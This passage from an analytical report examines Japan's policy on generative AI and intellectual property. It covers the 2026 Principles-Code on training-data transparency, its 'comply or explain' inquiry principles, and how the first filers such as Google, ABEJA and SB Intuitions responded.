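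The economy ministry's *メディアの高品質な知識資産を活用したRAGデータベースの構築* sets out a plan to record how much AI systems refer to each source and divide the licence income accordingly. This avoids much of the difficulty of tracing which of a billion texts influenced a model's parameters, because a database can log which articles a service has looked up. Publishers also have a stronger legal position here, since answers that go beyond minor use generally need permission. The project is also testing a common contract, which could spare small publishers from negotiating alone.

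Bria has taken a similar approach in the United States. In March 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a trade association representing about 2,200 news and magazine organisations, announced an opt-in licence with Bria that pays participating members a share of revenue based on use of their content. Bria is also developing a product that bases its answers on these publishers' material.

### Payment in the 2026 plan

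The intellectual property plan of June 2026 keeps the voluntary approach but supports it with public money. Under the plan, the Agency for Cultural Affairs will run studies and pilot projects on supplying works as data for payment, over several years and in several creative fields, and then spread the models that succeed. The agency and the economy ministry will also continue to bring AI companies and creators together to share information, including on the state of licensing. The plan's section on AI proposes neither a levy nor a statutory right to payment.

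It is not clear how much money the pilots will receive. The agency's budget paper of February 2026 shows ¥17.5 billion for its creator support programme, but this must also pay for training, overseas promotion and work towards a digital manga platform.

The plan also calls for a review of AI services that summarise websites, including whether they should have to follow robots.txt. The Fair Trade Commission will take part alongside the Cabinet Office and the Agency for Cultural Affairs. Its involvement could matter to publishers because competition law can sometimes address unequal bargaining power, which copyright law does little about. So far, the government has promised only to clarify the issues in the short to medium term.

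## Transparency through guidance: from the report to the 2026 code

Creators and users who need evidence about a model's training data depend on what its developer will disclose. The 2024 report asked companies to disclose more but did not require it. Two years later the government turned that request into the Principles Code, which companies can publicly accept.

### What the panel expected in 2024

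The actions that the panel "expected" are separate from legal duties. For example, whether a developer publishes its data policy does not by itself determine whether it infringes copyright.

The panel expected AI developers and AI providers to:

- disclose their policy on collecting training data and their training method
- keep the development and use of their systems traceable where feasible
- use crawlers that respect robots.txt
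- state in their terms of use how people may and may not use the system

Companies could keep their trade secrets. This allowance is wide, because the make-up of a training set is often what a developer most wants to hide from competitors.

The panel asked less of the other groups. It expected users to follow the provider's terms and to check output against existing works before publishing it. It expected rights holders to consider technical barriers and licences. The secretariat's November 2024 guide for rights holders restated the report and added no duties for companies.

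The panel hoped that creators would supply good data to developers they trusted, that those developers would build better systems, and that people would use the systems to create new works. This is still the aim in the intellectual property plan of June 2026. But creators can't tell which developers to trust if they know nothing about how those developers collect data.

### From the AI Promotion Act to the code

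The panel met again on 24 October 2025, after a break of 18 months. In the meantime Japan had passed its first general AI law, the AI Promotion Act, which set up an AI strategy headquarters under the prime minister and required a national plan. The Act mainly encourages research and use, and as passed in 2025 it imposed no penalties. The secretariat nevertheless took the Act's principles as grounds for a code on transparency. The national plan, which the cabinet adopted that December, also called for transparency that would help protect intellectual property, and for advice services to deal with infringement by generative AI.

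The panel was discussing a voluntary guideline by its ninth meeting, according to the minutes of the tenth (AI時代の知的財産権検討会, 2025). It considered a first draft on 12 December 2025. The consultation draft named as models the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, and the Stewardship Code, which asks institutional investors to follow each of its principles or explain why they do not ("comply or explain").

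The public consultation ran from 26 December 2025 to 26 January 2026 and drew 2,161 comments, 99 of them from companies and organisations. According to the secretariat's summary, some respondents wanted a binding code, or legislation if too many companies ignored a voluntary one. In April the panel took papers from both sides. Its minutes list papers from the newspapers, an anti-piracy body, the software industry and the Japan Intellectual Property Association on 21 April, and from book publishers, broadcasters, record companies and the electronics industry on 23 April.

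The secretariat presented a revised draft on 18 August 2026. The minutes of that meeting, AI時代の知的財産権検討会 (2026), record what had changed:

- The text now stated that the code was not legally binding and did not force companies to reveal trade secrets or security information.
- Several kinds of business dropped out of its scope.
- A company that gave grounds for saying it was technically impossible to answer an inquiry would count as having explained itself.
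- The reference to the EU's AI Act disappeared, because the secretariat thought it misleading in a non-binding text.

One change went the other way. The secretariat deleted an exception for open-source software after both AI businesses and rights holders had questioned it.

Overall, the revision favoured AI companies. Yosuke Okada, the panel member from ABEJA, said the new version was easier to comply with. Two days after the meeting, the Business Software Alliance, an international industry group, welcomed the changes, including the narrower scope. The panel approved the draft without objection and left the final wording to the chair. The government published the code on 25 August.

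### Who the code covers

The final text, the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, applies to developers that supply generative AI systems to the public and to providers that build such systems into services for the public. "The public" includes a large group of specified people as well as people in general. Developers and providers can be individuals or companies.

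The code covers any service supplied to Japan, even if the company has no office there. A service counts as supplied to Japan if Japanese citizens can use it, so in practice the code covers most of the world's well-known chatbots and image generators.

The code does not cover researchers who offer nothing to the public or, in principle, contractors that handle only part of a project. It also does not cover a company that adapts a general model to a client's own data for the client's internal use, provided the tool generates only from that data. If the company sells an adapted model across a whole industry, the code applies only to what the company added, and the developer of the general model is responsible for the rest.

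Industry-specific systems are exempt from the code if they are very unlikely to produce infringing material. Toshiko Takenaka, a panel member, had pressed for this because she did not want the code to cover data for robots and other physical machines, where the copyright risk is low. Tamura and Ueno asked why general-purpose systems that are just as unlikely to produce infringing material should not be exempt too. The secretariat answered that a wider exemption might let companies avoid the code in ways that defeat its purpose. This concern is reasonable because nobody checks whether companies that claim the exemption qualify for it.

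### What companies publish

Under Principle 1, a company publishes an outline of its models, data and safeguards on a public website. For each model, it gives the name, version history, design, terms of use and training method. For the data, it gives the types of material, what it obtained from private or public datasets, whether it crawled the web and whether it used synthetic data. It also names its crawlers and states their purpose and when they collected data.

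The company then reports what it does to protect intellectual property. The list of measures is longer than the panel's in 2024 and includes obeying paywalls and robots.txt, trying to avoid pirate sites, keeping training logs for a certain period, limiting infringing output, attaching marks of origin, and running a contact point for rights holders.

The secretariat supplied sample answers in a companion paper, the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*. The sample answer for web crawling is "Conducted", and the one for private datasets is "Obtained through license agreement". Creators learn almost nothing from answers this short. The crawler names are more useful, because website owners need them to refuse the right programs in robots.txt.

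The paper also contains a sample explanation, in which a company declines to name a firm whose model it has licensed, citing a confidential contract. This was the only sample, and Okumura asked the secretariat for more so that companies and rights holders could see what a good explanation looked like. The secretariat agreed to work on a list of questions and answers.

"Comply or explain" applies to all three principles. A company that accepts the code publishes a statement of acceptance, describes how it carries out each principle and gives reasons for any it does not follow. It then files a form with the secretariat and should normally update its page every year. If its terms of service cancel a principle in practice, it must explain why it wrote them that way, rather than just point to the clause.

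### When a company should answer an inquiry

Principles 2 and 3 deal with individual questions. Under both, the person asking supplies a web address or similar information, and the company says whether it is in the data used for training or testing. A provider that cannot answer names the model's developer instead.

| | Principle 2 | Principle 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | A person taking or preparing legal action to protect their rights, or their lawyer | A person who generated material with the company's system |
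| What they supply | The address, the grounds for asking, evidence of the legal action and the intended use of the answer | The address, the grounds for asking, the output, the prompt and the intended use of the answer |
| Can they use the answer in legal proceedings? | Yes, if that is the stated purpose | No |

If an illustrator finds AI output that closely resembles a drawing on her website and is preparing a claim, she can send the AI company the page's address and ask whether its crawlers covered the site or whether a supplier's data came from there. The company answers at the level of the site's domain. As a footnote clarifies, the principle does not cover questions about whether the drawing itself was in the data.

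For an illustrator with her own website, a "yes" is useful evidence that the developer had the chance to copy her work. It is much less useful to creators who post on a large social media platform, because almost any developer that crawled the web might truthfully answer "yes" about the platform's domain. These creators also cannot control the platform's robots.txt file.

Principle 3 is meant for cautious users. Someone who generates a picture and then finds a similar one on a website can ask about that site before publishing. The answer may persuade them to drop the picture, but they must pledge not to use the answer in litigation. Principle 3 therefore does not help an innocent user who needs evidence in court.

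The code sets no deadline, but a company should answer promptly within a reasonable period. It may charge a fee or limit the number of requests, as long as this does not discourage people from asking. It only has to check information it can easily access. If it believes the answer is a trade secret, it can refuse, but it should first consider the request sincerely and talk to the person who made it.

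Under a further qualification to Principle 2, an AI company that is itself the opponent in the legal action may consider its own litigation strategy when deciding how to respond. This weakens the principle in the cases where creators need it most. Atsushi Okada, the lawyer on the panel, questioned how far companies would cooperate voluntarily once a dispute had begun or was close. The secretariat replied that the defendant is sometimes someone other than the AI company, and that companies in some foreign lawsuits had disclosed information without a formal order. If a company does not cooperate, the creator has to use civil procedure, in which one party can put questions to the other or ask the court to order it to produce documents.

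### The first filings

The secretariat began accepting filings on 26 October 2026. Its list the next day showed five filers, all of which had filed on the first day: ABEJA, Google, Truth-Science, By My Side Labs and SB Intuitions, SoftBank's language-model company. OpenAI and Microsoft were not on the list, though a filing can take time to appear. 春夏冬 (2026), in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず*, compared three of the five filers' disclosures.

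Google published the outline that Principle 1 calls for, with its crawlers and a control that lets website owners keep their content out of training. It declined Principles 2 and 3, saying that disclosure by individual web address did not reflect current technical reality. It gave three reasons:

- A model is not a database, and the original data and addresses are not stored in it.
- Google has no mechanism for telling outsiders reliably whether it used a particular address in training.
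- Answering could reveal trade secrets or information relevant to safety.

The first reason is irrelevant because the inquiry concerns the training data, and a developer can keep a record of that separately from the model. The lack of a reliable mechanism is a more serious difficulty, particularly for data that has passed through several suppliers. But under the code, a company that says it has not set up a system for answering should also say when it expects to have one. Google gave no date and presented the obstacle as technical. The code accepts technical impossibility as an explanation, but an outsider can hardly judge whether Google's obstacle qualifies.

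ABEJA also declined, saying that it does not hold the addresses from which its training datasets came. It added that some of the datasets are public and invited people to search them. This explanation is probably sufficient under the code, since a company need only check what it can easily access. But a company with poor records therefore has fewer questions to answer than one with good records. The training logs in Principle 1 might eventually correct this, if companies record sources in them and keep the logs long enough.

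SB Intuitions accepted both principles. It will tell rights holders and users whether an address is in its data or among its sources, within what it judges reasonable given the records it holds. It has published a policy on the scope and timing of its answers, and takes requests through an online form. Its example suggests that at least some developers of language models can answer such requests, though it does not show that a company with Google's volume of data could. It will not be clear how much SB Intuitions considers reasonable to disclose until creators have sent in requests.

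### Is a voluntary code enough?

*Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026) reported that the Japanese public was sceptical of the code when the government adopted it, because it was not binding. A company that never files faces no penalty beyond being left off a list. Filing also proves little. According to the filing form, the secretariat confirms that the business is operating and that its page is online, but does not check the page against the code or answer questions from third parties.

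On 18 August, Kiyoshi Shin asked whether a small company could decline the inquiries because it could not afford them. The secretariat said it would be hard to accept cost alone as an explanation. But a company that gave this explanation would still appear on the list, because no official would review it. The drafters also asked people not to criticise a company immediately just for withholding some items under Principle 1.

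Companies have reasons for wanting a light code. In its comments on the draft, the Japan Internet Providers Association supported transparency in principle but argued that a model's architecture is technical intellectual property, so a company that publishes it gives away what the code is supposed to protect. This is a good argument against detailed disclosure of architecture, but a weaker one against disclosing which websites a crawler visited. Most creators want to know which websites were visited, and competitors would learn much less from it.

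The other common defence of the code is that the government can revise it quickly, without going to parliament. The government has promised to do so based on how companies respond and what other countries do. Okumura thought the code useful mainly as a starting point for talks between AI companies and the people their systems affect, because neither side yet knows what information to ask for or offer. If so, an imperfect first version does little harm as long as the government revises it.

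A voluntary code also avoids the difficulty of enforcing Japanese rules against companies based abroad. Google's filing shows that the code can get a large foreign company to publish an explanation of its refusal, but it did not get Google to answer inquiries.

The European Union instead imposes legal duties through Article 53 of its AI Act. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content, using an official template, and have a policy for respecting owners' opt-outs. The panel had described both duties in its 2024 report. Japan's Principle 1 covers similar topics, but lets a company omit an item if it explains why.

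"Comply or explain" came from finance, where an investor's clients can move their money if they find an explanation poor. Creators have no such power over an AI company, since Article 30-4 usually lets it train on their work even if they dislike its explanation. Business customers have some power, and one respondent to the consultation hoped they would use the disclosures to vet AI suppliers. The Digital Agency is also considering whether to include the code in its guidelines on government use of generative AI.

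The code is not law, but pressure from customers could lead companies to follow it, and some in the industry are wary of this. Yosuke Okada asked the government to ensure that the code did not become an excessive burden in public tenders or stock exchange listings. The secretariat told the panel that it would have to consider legislation if voluntary answers to inquiries proved inadequate.
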